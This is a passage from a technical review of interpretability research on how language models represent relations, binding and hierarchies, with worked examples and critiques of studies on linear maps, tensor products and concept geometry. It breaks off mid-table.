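Linearity also depends on how often the facts appear in the network's training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the text used to train three models. For the two OLMo models, they could do this at successive stages of training. They then computed linear maps for factual relations from the collection that Hernandez and colleagues had used.

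Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with the number of appearances of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Causality was reliably above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes form below these thresholds, and that three models are too few to establish how the threshold changes with size.

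Frequency is hard to separate from the number of possible answers. Countries and their capitals appear together very often, and the collection contains only 24 capitals. Most people's fathers are rarely mentioned, and the collection contains 968 fathers. But the number of answers stays the same throughout training, so it can't explain why a relation becomes linear partway through.

These results reduce the number of relations that need a non-linear explanation. The relations without good maps are mostly ones that the models often get wrong. Of the 24 relations that Merullo and colleagues compared, only two had an accuracy far above their causality, the one linking products to the companies that make them and the one linking stars to their constellations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, although causality was only 44% and a star and its constellation had appeared together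 about 21 times on average. How the model does this is an open question.

### Linearity and hallucination

If linear maps are more than a convenient summary, they should help predict how models behave. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested this with questions about things that don't exist. For each of 15 relations, they asked four models 200 questions, such as ones asking for the CEO of "Dalete Systems" or the country of "Tedoso Hall". The right response was to decline to answer, so they counted any definite answer as a hallucination.

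To measure how linear a relation is, they fitted a linear map to three quarters of its real examples, then tested on the remaining quarter how much closer in angle the map brought the subject's vector to the object's. The models hallucinated more on relations that scored higher, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across the four models. An earlier version of the work, with only six relations, reported correlations between 0.78 and 0.82.

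Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it too easy to produce an answer. Suppose that, in the map from musicians to instruments, an invented musician has the vector (1, 1). Then *Ws* + *b* is (3, 0), and the map predicts "trumpet" as readily as it did for Miles Davis. A linear map gives an output for every input and cannot signal that the subject is unknown. If a model has to look up each CEO separately, a failed lookup might be easier to detect.

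The models' mistakes about real subjects fit this explanation. Their wrong answers were more often of the right kind when the relation was highly linear, such as a real country when the answer should have been a country. But the evidence is correlational, and Lu and colleagues did not alter the maps to see whether hallucinations changed. A plausible country is also easier to guess than a plausible CEO, whatever the model's internal method. Their controls suggest that linearity matters beyond this difference in guessing, but they don't fully separate the two effects.

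### What a failed map shows

When a linear map fails, the relation may be stored in some other way, or the method may have been too weak to find a map that exists. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026; on the programme of the ICML machine-learning conference) provides evidence that the older method can be too weak. Valer and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vector for a sentence, computed with no question attached. The probe had to reproduce the probabilities the model gave each permitted answer when a question was attached, such as what tense the sentence was in. For comparison, they trained the same probe after shuffling the vectors among the sentences (a permutation null).

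On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's agreement with the language model Llama-3.1 was 0.95 for tense and 0.94 for whether a sentence was true. Shuffling reduced these scores to 0.36 and 0.49. The older method of Hernandez and colleagues came close to the probe only on truth. In the smaller model Gemma-2, it scored 0.48 on tense, while the probe again scored 0.95. Someone who had used only the older method might have concluded that Gemma-2 did not represent tense linearly.

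The comparison is not entirely fair to the older method, which used five examples for each map and a different prompt, while the probe learned from thousands of sentences. The difference in training data is also a reason to doubt the CEO result. Hernandez and colleagues tried an ordinary regression as one alternative, but they fitted it to only eight examples of vectors with thousands of entries. Eight examples leave most of such a map undetermined, so the regression's failure is weak evidence that no good map exists.

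But the new test doesn't show that the CEO relation is linear. Tense, language and truth are properties of a single sentence, and none of the questions had more than 20 permitted answers. A linear probe would probably do well on such questions even if it did badly on hundreds of names. Valer and colleagues also ran no interventions, so their results support formation claims but not use claims.

A more convincing test of the CEO relation would use as many companies as possible, fit the map to some of them and test it on the rest, at every layer. Lu and colleagues' measurements come closest to this, and they suggest that the failure is partial. For companies left out of the fitting, the map improved the cosine similarity by 0.62, compared with 0.94 for landmarks and their countries. Some of this improvement may come from the map pointing towards people's names in general rather than towards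 the right person.

Even a thorough search that found no linear map would not favour the relational account. Ravfogel and colleagues describe an older theory in which a network's weights work as an associative memory, storing each subject-object pair separately. The vectors for the subjects and objects can then be random and nearly at right angles to one another. If GPT-J stores companies and their CEOs this way, the arrangement of the company vectors does not match that of the CEO vectors, and both the relational and linear accounts fail.

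## How could a network record which item stands in which role?

The simplest way to represent a scene with two animals is to add their vectors. If the duck is (1, 0) and the capybara is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whichever animal is on top. Wattenberg and Viégas use this example in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* to show that adding features records which things are present but not how they are related. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently bad at representing such relations. Many people have since replied by proposing ways to bind an item to its role, mostly using matrices, tensors or references between tokens.

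### Binding with matrices

The *W* in a linear relational embedding is a matrix. To bind with matrices, a network applies one matrix, *A*, to the animal on top and another, *B*, to the animal underneath, then adds the results:

*r* = *Ax* + *By*

Suppose *A* leaves every vector unchanged and *B* swaps its two entries. With the duck on top, the capybara's (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and the sum is (2, 0). With the capybara on top, the sum is (0, 2), so the two scenes have different vectors. Two dimensions are too few, though, because "duck on top" and "capybara underneath" both contribute (1, 0), so a scene with only one animal would be ambiguous. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random matrix turns each animal's vector to a new direction, nearly at a right angle to the old ones. A later layer can then use a dot product to detect each animal in each role.

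Transformers already do something similar when an attention head transforms the vector at one token and adds the result to the vector at another. If they bind items to roles this way, a sparse autoencoder would probably find one direction for "duck on top" and another for "duck underneath", with no indication that both concern ducks. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and raise the possibility that they make steering unreliable. For example, a probe for toxic language might detect an echo of the previous word's toxicity. If the current word's own feature mattered more for what the model wrote next, steering with the probe's direction would have little effect.

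### Binding with tensors

The tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed as a binding method in 1990, gives each role a vector too. Let "top" be (1, 0) and "bottom" be (0, 1). To bind the duck to the top, we multiply each entry of the duck's vector by each entry of the role's vector and write the four results in a grid. We do the same for the capybara and the bottom, then add the two grids:

| Duck on capybara | top | bottom |
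|---|---|---|
| duck | 1 | 0 |
| capybara | 0 | 1 |

This is the identity matrix. If the animals change places, the ones move to the other diagonal:

| Capybara on duck | top | bottom |
|---|---|---|
| duck | 0 | 1 |
| capybara | 1 | 0 |

To find out which animal is on top, we multiply the matrix by the vector for "top". The result is the matrix's left-hand column. In the first scene this is (1, 0), the vector for the duck, and in the second it is (0, 1), the vector for the capybara. The method also works with less tidy vectors, as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

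The main drawback is size. Binding two vectors of 4,000 entries each would take a grid of 16 million numbers, far more than a layer holds. A network would have to compress the grid or use much shorter vectors for its items and roles.

Two roles are also not enough for the earlier scene with the duck on the capybara and the frog on the turtle. The "top" column would contain the duck's vector plus the frog's, with no record of which animal was on the capybara. One solution is to multiply the duck's vector directly by the capybara's and the frog's by the turtle's. Another is to use more specific roles, such as "top of the first pair".

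### Binding with references

A network can also leave the two animals' vectors at their own tokens and mark them as belonging together. Programmers link data this way with pointers, which give the location of another piece of data, and with identifiers, such as a customer number that appears in two database tables.

Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt as evidence that language models use identifiers. Two tokens belong together if their vectors nearly match within a small subspace. The duck and the capybara might both have (0.3, 0.9) there, while the frog and the turtle both have (−0.8, 0.2). These numbers needn't mean anything, and another sentence could use different ones as long as the members of each pair matched and the two pairs differed. A separate feature could record which member of a pair is on top.

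In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when identifiers develop. They trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising who was tall. When Li and Webb intervened on the identifiers, the answer flipped as predicted 100% of the time, both in a transformer and in a simpler network with no attention heads. The rate fell to 44% when each training token served only as a name or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more than attention for this kind of binding, at least in small networks.

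Large models may combine several methods. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) distinguishes between identifying an item by its place in the order and identifying it by the word itself. For example, a model asked which box the jam is in can use the second method and look for the word "jam".

### A grid of entities and relations

The most detailed evidence on binding in larger models comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui's *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026). They generated short passages that gave several facts about each of several people or objects. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the entities and relations in order of introduction. Jose is entity 2 and "lives in" is relation 2, so they assigned Berlin the pair (2, 2).

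Dai and colleagues then tried to predict these pairs from the activation vectors of words like "Berlin" in the middle layers of two language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the few directions that best predict a set of numbers. Two to five directions were enough to account for about 95% of the variation in the numbers (an R² of 0.95) across 13 patterns of who had which facts. Plotted along the two strongest directions, the vectors formed a rough grid, with a cell for each pair of entity and relation.

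The researchers tested whether the models used the grid by asking questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model had to infer from the example that the question was about where Jose lived. The researchers moved the vector for "Berlin" to 10,000 points on the grid's plane and recorded the model's score for "Berlin" as the answer. The score was highest in the cell for (2, 2) and fell smoothly with distance. Disturbing the vectors within the grid's subspace reduced accuracy significantly, while disturbing them in a random subspace had little or no effect.

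Another intervention changed the relation number in the example. In a passage about a brush made in China and designed in France, raising this number from 1 to 2 should change the answer from "China" to "France". Such interventions consistently raised the score of the expected answer and lowered that of the original one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model takes the relation number from the example and the entity number from the question, then combines them at the last token to look up the word in the matching cell.

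This would solve the problem of the two pairs of animals. The duck is entity 1 and the frog is entity 2, so "capybara" goes in the cell for (1, 1) and "turtle" in the cell for (2, 1). If the duck and the frog swap places in the sentence, the duck becomes entity 2, and asking what it is standing on retrieves "turtle".

The grid doesn't just reflect the order of words. When the researchers shuffled the later facts but kept the original numbering, R² stayed at around 0.8. Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions. But the grid moved between topics. In an earlier version of the work, Dai and colleagues reported that directions fitted on one topic usually gave an R² between 0.45 and 0.8 on another. Adding a constant vector to correct for the change of topic improved the fit.

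All these passages were synthetic. In a dataset of real documents, the signal appeared when the text resembled the training examples, so it is unclear how much models use the grid when processing ordinary text.

### Tensor products as a common framework

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that tensor products could explain why several interpretability methods work. They trained an encoder to imitate a network's activation vectors. The encoder gives each item and each role a vector, takes the tensor product of each item's vector with its role's vector, adds up these products, and applies a linear map to turn the sum into an activation vector.

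They started with small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. When they replaced the networks' own vectors with the encoder's imitations, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. They then tested sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", treating subject, verb and object as the roles. The encoder accounted for over 90% of the variation in three models built to produce sentence vectors. For three general language models, we know only that the figure was above 60%.

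Zhang and McCoy also used the encoder to predict the effects of an intervention. Given "the actor will see the student", a language model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Researchers can change the answer to "linguist" by copying in activations from a sentence about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the activations by replacing "actor" with "linguist" in the subject role of the tensor product. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the calculated and copied activations had a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

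These results don't distinguish tensor products from a plain sum of directions. The sentences used five verbs and 77 occupations, each of which could be subject or object, making 159 combinations of word and role. For the interventions, the encoder had 128 dimensions for words and four for roles. Their tensor product has 512 dimensions, enough to give every combination its own independent direction. A sum of 159 unrelated directions could therefore have fitted the activations just as well.

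Combinations missing from the training data are more informative. An encoder trained on "chef" only as an object can still represent "chef" as a subject if it combines separate parts for the word and the role. If each combination has its own unrelated direction instead, there is no basis for predicting how the encoder will represent a new one. Zhang and McCoy report that their encoder did generalise to missing combinations, although they describe this experiment as exploratory.

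It also helps to give the tensor product too few dimensions for each pairing of item and role to have its own direction. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) did this with the network trained on Othello games. A linear probe needs 192 directions for the board, because each of the 64 squares can be empty, "mine" or "yours". The paper's probe instead learnt a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three states, and a map from the activations to a matrix that binds squares to states.

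With 64 dimensions for the squares, this probe was just the linear probe written in another form. With 52, it had to share structure between squares, and it still reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probe's parameters. A standard compression of the linear probe to the same size reached only 85%. The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, with about 60% of their nearest neighbours belonging to adjacent squares. The 192 directions are therefore related in a way that a list of them would not show. Interventions based on the new probe changed the network's moves as predicted, but so did interventions based on the linear probe. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the network itself uses tensor products.

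### Separate encoding of features and their combinations

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes instead that a network uses the same neurons to record both which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

To test this, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on one layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Its reconstructions of the activation vectors were imperfect, so Claflin added a component to correct them using weighted sums of the features and products of pairs of features. Training the two together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with the autoencoder alone. It also reduced by about 52% a measure of how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstructions replaced the real activations.

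Most of this improvement came from the linear part, the weighted sums, which alone reduced the difference in predictions by 50.9%. Adding the products increased the reduction only to 51.9%. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of the missing combinations as ordinary features. The added component also made the system about 50% larger, so some improvement was to be expected.

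Claflin also looked for combinations that affected the model's output. Changing one of the added component's features altered the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (*p* = 0.027). Claflin had picked this feature out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same two properties, so the result is weaker evidence than a *p*-value of 0.027 would normally be. All the evidence comes from one layer of one model, and Claflin leaves tests on other models to future work.

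Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't explain binding. The product of a duck feature and a capybara feature is the same whichever animal is on top. The product could differ only if the features already specified each animal's role.

### Is binding a distinct mode of representation?

There is a good case for treating binding as a linear account with more dimensions. If we write the rows of a tensor product end to end, we get an ordinary vector. "Duck on top" contributes one direction, "capybara underneath" another, and the scene is their sum. Reading an item back out is also a linear operation. The grid that Dai and colleagues found has one direction for the entity number and another for the relation number, and they describe it as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis.

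Some of this agreement may come from the methods. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) estimates the directions for identifiers by subtracting average activations, and notes that this could miss binding that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. Partial least squares can also find only linear structure.

The view that features are directions leaves open how "duck on top" and "duck underneath" are related. With 10,000 items and ten roles, it allows 100,000 unrelated directions. A tensor product builds a direction for every pairing from only 10,010 vectors, one for each item and one for each role, so it predicts the direction even for an item in a role it has never filled. But it is best understood as a stricter version of the same view, because it still represents a scene as a sum of directions and adds a claim about how those directions are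 built.

Identifiers are a stronger candidate for a distinct way of representing relations. The duck's identifier, (0.3, 0.9), is meaningless by itself, and we learn what the duck belongs with only by finding another vector that matches. Closeness between two vectors therefore represents a relation between two items, as the relational account claims, and the items' own properties don't determine that relation. An identifier can still lie in a linear subspace and be added to the rest of the vector, so the two accounts are compatible here.

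The relational reading is right only if the network responds to the match itself. Dai and colleagues moved the vectors on each side of the lookup and changed the answers in both cases, as we would expect if the model compares them. A more direct check would move both by the same amount. This would preserve the match, so the answer should stay the same.

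## Is hierarchy represented by the arrangement of concepts?

A network could store a hierarchy as the right-angled tree described earlier, in which each vector is also a sum of features, one for the item and one for each of its ancestors. So after finding a tree in a network's activations, we still need to know whether the network uses the tree and whether a sum of ancestor features would produce the same measurements.

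### Grammatical trees

The oldest of these results is the BERT finding that the right-angled tree was meant to explain. Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. In "the old dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" hang from "chased", "the" and "old" hang from "dog", and "a" hangs from "cat". "Old" is one step from "dog" and three steps from "cat". "Chased" and "a" are neighbours in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree.

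Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in BERT and in ELMo, an older language model. Their structural probe is a matrix *B* that transforms the activation vector *h* of each word. For any two words *i* and *j* in a sentence, it should satisfy

‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖² ≈ number of steps from *i* to *j*

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Training adjusts *B* to make the average error as small as possible. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains, the same *B* has to work for every sentence, and it can ignore any part of the vectors that has nothing to do with grammar.

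Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for both models, but not for the baselines. If we transform the vectors and connect each word to its nearest neighbours, we get roughly the tree a person would draw, as Hewitt shows in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*.

We need a second probe to tell whether "old" depends on "dog" or the reverse. This probe, which comes from the same work and is also described in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), fits the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree. "Dog" has depth 1 and "old" has depth 2, so "old" must depend on "dog". Neither probe gives the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) similarly criticizes the distance probe because it was designed to capture the presence of a link but not its type or direction.

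These results support only a formation claim, because Hewitt and Manning read the vectors without changing them. A sum of ancestor features would also explain the results of both probes, because in the right-angled tree the squared distance between two nodes equals the number of edges between them, and the squared length of each node's vector equals its depth.

### Right angles between parent and child

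The hierarchy of dogs, mammals and animals is the same in every sentence, unlike a grammatical tree. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived the expected geometry of such hierarchies from how a model chooses its next word. The model has a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of each vector with its final activation vector, and tokens with higher dot products are more probable.

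Suppose we want a vector for "animal" that makes animal words more probable when we add it to the final activation vector. It should raise the scores of "dog" and "robin" equally, or it would also push the model towards mammals or towards birds. All animal words should therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words should have a dot product of zero. From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that

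animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

so the vector for a category is at a right angle to the step down to any of its subcategories. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at a right angle to (2, 0, 0). Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal part. We can also write the equation as mammal · animal = animal · animal, which is the test for "is a kind of" that worked in the right-angled tree.

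A second prediction concerns categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish. Park and colleagues represent this set by a polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions) whose corners are the three categories' vectors. Here the polytope is a triangle. Its edges are the differences between the vectors, and the theory predicts that they are all at right angles to the animal vector.

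To test this, the researchers used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They whitened the token vectors, so that the dimensions of the space were uncorrelated and had equal spread, and then estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words.

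A member of the category should score 1 and any other word 0. The remaining members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine similarity between a parent's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to 0, as predicted. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

Park and colleagues also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation vector. This typically multiplied the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average, it barely changed the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word, although it often shifted the odds for individual pairs of words by a factor of about three in either direction.

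This intervention is weak evidence that the model uses the representation. The model computes its output by taking dot products of the final vector with the token vectors, so the effect follows from the token vectors alone and would be the same for any sentence. The researchers say they do not address the model's internal structure.

### Do random categories have the same geometry?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data give similar results. They made up categories of unrelated words and found that these also formed polytopes and had the same right angles. Even joy and sadness seemed to be at right angles, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. They attributed these results to the whitening, which makes almost everything nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions.

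We can see the problem with four unrelated words: "spoon", "Tuesday", "gravel" and "violin". Suppose that whitening puts each on its own axis, and that the vector for a category is the average of its words. Let a "snib" be any of the four words and a "small snib" be either of the first two:

| Category | spoon | Tuesday | gravel | violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snib | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| small snib | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
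| step from snib to small snib | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |

The dot product of the first and last rows is zero, so this meaningless hierarchy passes the test. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens but only about 2,000 dimensions, so whitening can't put every pair of tokens at an exact right angle, though it can come close for most pairs.

Kiho Park replied that the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word lists, the vector for sadness had a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the vector for joy and 0.68 with the difference between the two vectors. The second similarity should be 0 for a parent and child, so joy and sadness do not show the geometry that the theory predicts only for hierarchies. But Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper adds several.

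In one baseline, the researchers replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine similarity was far from 0. We should expect this if the two vectors are unrelated, because subtracting one from the other leaves a difference that points away from the one subtracted. For example, if the parent of "small snib" were a category containing only "gravel" and "violin", the cosine similarity would be about −0.71. Near-orthogonality between random vectors is therefore not enough to produce the result.

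For another baseline, the researchers shuffled the token vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France". The right angles between parents and children remained. The critics were correct on this point, because the original result only required each child's words to be among its parent's words, as they are for snibs.

In the last baseline, Park and colleagues reduced this overlap by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample was missing some of the child's words. If we estimate "snib" without "spoon", its vector is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its cosine similarity with the step down to "small snib" is about −0.41. The shuffled vectors lost their right angles in a similar way, but the real vectors kept theirs. Leaving "dog" out of the sample for "animal" presumably matters little because the other animal words share the same component.

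A narrower form of the claim about right angles therefore holds. Gemma's token vectors have shared components that follow the hierarchy, beyond what the overlap between word lists would produce. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also support this, since their vectors were similar in the real data but nearly at right angles after shuffling.

The polytopes are much less informative, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, whatever the words mean. A stricter prediction is that the words of each category cluster at that category's corner, but Park conceded that in practice they are somewhat scattered.

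The remaining claim is about how concepts are arranged in the output layer, and a sum of ancestor features fully explains that arrangement. Park and colleagues describe "bird" as "animal" plus a component at a right angle to it, and they present their theory as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis. They suggest using sparse autoencoders to find "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird" as two features, since the vectors for "animal" and "bird" are too similar to separate easily.

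The right angles may not need to be exact either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near one another in text to predict the geometry of word2vec, an early method for computing word vectors. It predicts that the directions of greatest variation will separate the largest branches of a hierarchy first and then the smaller ones. The paper also found the same pattern in large language models. If this explanation is right, a model could acquire the geometry because people write about dogs and cats in similar ways, without needing to learn that both are mammals.

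### Family trees and cones

Networks trained on family trees can learn a geometry that looks quite different from a sum of ancestor features. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, trained small networks to predict who was descended from whom, using only two numbers to represent each person. The networks placed each person's descendants inside a cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge with its tip at that person. All the wedges had the same shape and pointed the same way. After a suitable transformation, their sides are horizontal and vertical, and one person is a descendant of another if both of the first person's numbers are lower than the second person's.

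Suppose that Ada has two children, Ben and Cleo, and that Ben has a daughter, Dora:

| Person | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1 |
| Dora | 1 | 2 |

Dora is below Ben on both numbers, so she is his descendant. She is below Cleo on the first number but above her on the second, so she is not Cleo's descendant.

Each column ranks the whole family, so these numbers describe a person's position relative to the others, unlike height or age. The two rankings agree about a pair of people only if one is descended from the other. We learn that Dora is Ben's descendant by comparing their positions, as the relational account claims. The cone also needs only two directions however large the family is, while a right-angled tree for a family of 15 would need 14.

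With a 15-person tree, the cone appeared from nine random starting points, and it also appeared for less regular trees. But the researchers allowed only two dimensions, which is too few to fit a right-angled tree. A network with thousands of dimensions doesn't have this restriction. When Baek and colleagues trained small networks on 18 family relations at once, including aunt and brother-in-law, the networks developed features for generation and gender, which are properties of a single person.

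The revised version, *Investigating Representation Universality*, looks for cones in language models. The researchers described a fictional family in the prompt and asked who was related to whom. They trained a cone probe to find a subspace of the activations in which the cone rule held. They then used activation patching, copying in activations from a run with a different family tree, and the models' answers changed to match the new tree. The results held across five models.

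This supports a use claim, since the models evidently draw on information in the subspace. It does not show that they use the cone rule, because a probe that picks out a subspace could find a cone even in a sum of ancestor features. Suppose a model represents Ben by a Ben feature, Cleo by a Cleo feature, and Dora by the Ben feature plus a Dora feature. A linear map can send these three features to (−2, −1), (−1, −3) and (−1, −1). Adding (4, 4) to everyone's position gives the positions in the table. Dora's position, for example, is (4, 4) + (−2, −1) + (−1, −1) = (1, 2).

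Copying in another family's activations would also change the answers under either account, because it replaces the information whatever form it takes. A more informative test would move Dora's representation gradually out of Ben's wedge and check whether the model's answer changes at the edge. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the true representation of a family tree in a language model looks like.

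### Maps from child to parent

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer and to single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies the middle layers and includes longer names such as "Babe Ruth". It uses five hierarchies (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) and keeps only the facts that the model had learned.

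Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, builds on the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues. For each level of each hierarchy, they computed a map from a child's vector to its parent's, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan". Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of child vectors. They predicted a child's parent by choosing the one whose direction had the highest dot product with the child's vector.

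The researchers tested each map on branches that it had not been fitted to. For locations, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania to compute the maps and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also intervened on the model. For example, they could subtract "part of France" from the vector for "Paris" at every layer and add "part of Germany", then check whether the model now considered Germany more likely than France. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

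| Hierarchy | Correct parent predicted | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| organisations | 93% | 57% |
| people | 89% | 65% |
| organisms | 72% | 57% |
| locations | 68% | 67% |
| research topics | 52% | 35% |

An ordinary linear classifier did worse than the method on every measure, even though it had access to some of the test data. Some of the method's mistakes were ones a person might make. For example, it correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans but then classified cetaceans as fish. One intervention made the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but another failed to make it treat the basketball player LeBron James as a tennis player.

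The successful interventions support the claim that Llama 3.1 8B uses the information in these linear directions. The evidence is much weaker for the larger Qwen3 14B. For organisms, the method predicted the right parent in that model 80% of the time, but only 12% of interventions worked. The model may use these facts in a form that the linear directions don't capture.

The directions were also specific to each hierarchy. Maps computed on one hierarchy often predicted parents in another reasonably well, but interventions based on them were much less successful and in some cases almost always failed. Within a hierarchy, the method worked best when the researchers limited the maps to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in these models.

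Sakata and colleagues then asked whether the hierarchies had the same shape even though they occupied different subspaces. They couldn't compare the hierarchies point by point, because a concept such as Japan has no counterpart in a hierarchy of organisms. They used persistent homology, which records how points form clusters and loops as we connect points that are further and further apart. On this measure, two hierarchies were 1.88 apart on average, while a hierarchy and a set of random nouns from ordinary texts were 4.87 apart.

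The relational account would lead us to look for this pattern, a similar shape in different directions. But some of the difference between the hierarchies and the nouns could come from how their vectors were processed. The hierarchy vectors had gone through the backwards maps, averaging and rescaling to length 1, while the noun vectors came straight from the model. A better baseline would be hierarchies with shuffled parents, processed in the same way.

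Even if the similarity is real, a sum of ancestor features could explain it. A network that gave every category its own feature would build a tree in each subspace, and two trees with similar branching would have similar shapes. The interventions replace one feature, "part of France", with another, so they don't test whether the model compares the vector for Paris with the vector for France.

### The direction of the relation

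"Animal" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "dog", and "dog" is a hyponym (a more specific term) of "animal". Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether models distinguish the two directions, and included synonyms and antonyms for comparison. They took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They averaged the activation vectors over each sentence and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. At its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms.

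Cosine similarity was far less informative. In the middle layers, it was almost the same for synonyms and antonyms, even though the probe could tell them apart. Diera and Scherp conclude that models don't encode these relations as overall similarity. This counts against the simplest relational account, in which closeness between whole vectors represents the relation. Closeness within a subspace could still represent it. Like distance, though, cosine similarity couldn't represent the direction of a hierarchy.

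To test direction, the researchers swapped the two words in each sentence, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on pairs that started as hypernyms and from 89% to 65% on pairs that started as hyponyms. The drop was also larger for pairs that started as hyponyms in the two smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2.

Diera and Scherp take this to mean that the models are biased towards hypernymy and don't represent direction in a balanced way. But the asymmetry might come from the probe instead. The correct label for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernym", so a probe that tended to predict "hyponym" in uncertain cases would do badly on exactly these pairs.

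A sum of ancestor features cannot by itself explain how the probe detected the direction of the relation, because the average of two fixed vectors is the same in either order. The model must use some form of binding as well. The probe's success also suggests that a relation such as hypernymy can have its own direction in the activations, shared across many pairs of words.

Diera and Scherp also intervened on Llama 3.1 8B using a sparse autoencoder. For each relation, they selected the 256 features to which a probe gave the most weight. Adding the hypernym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classed as hypernyms by 69 percentage points, and adding the hyponym features raised the share classed as hyponyms by 75 points. Removing the features changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect for 35% of hypernym pairs and 41% of hyponym pairs. The probe's margin of preference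 for the correct relation also fell about five times as much for hyponyms as for hypernyms. They suggest that the model spreads hypernymy redundantly over many features and concentrates hyponymy in a few.

Despite the interventions, these results support only formation claims. The researchers chose the features that mattered most to the probe, then measured how changing them affected the probe. They make no claim about the model's output, so we don't know whether the model would be less likely to treat a dog as an animal without those features.

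## Are orderings and analogies represented by arrangement or by shared directions?

A single direction can put historical events in order, but it doesn't suit the days of the week. If Monday had the lowest reading and Sunday the highest, they would be further apart than any other two days, although one follows the other. A circle avoids this problem by using two directions. The seasons, for example, could have these readings:

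| Season | First direction | Second direction |
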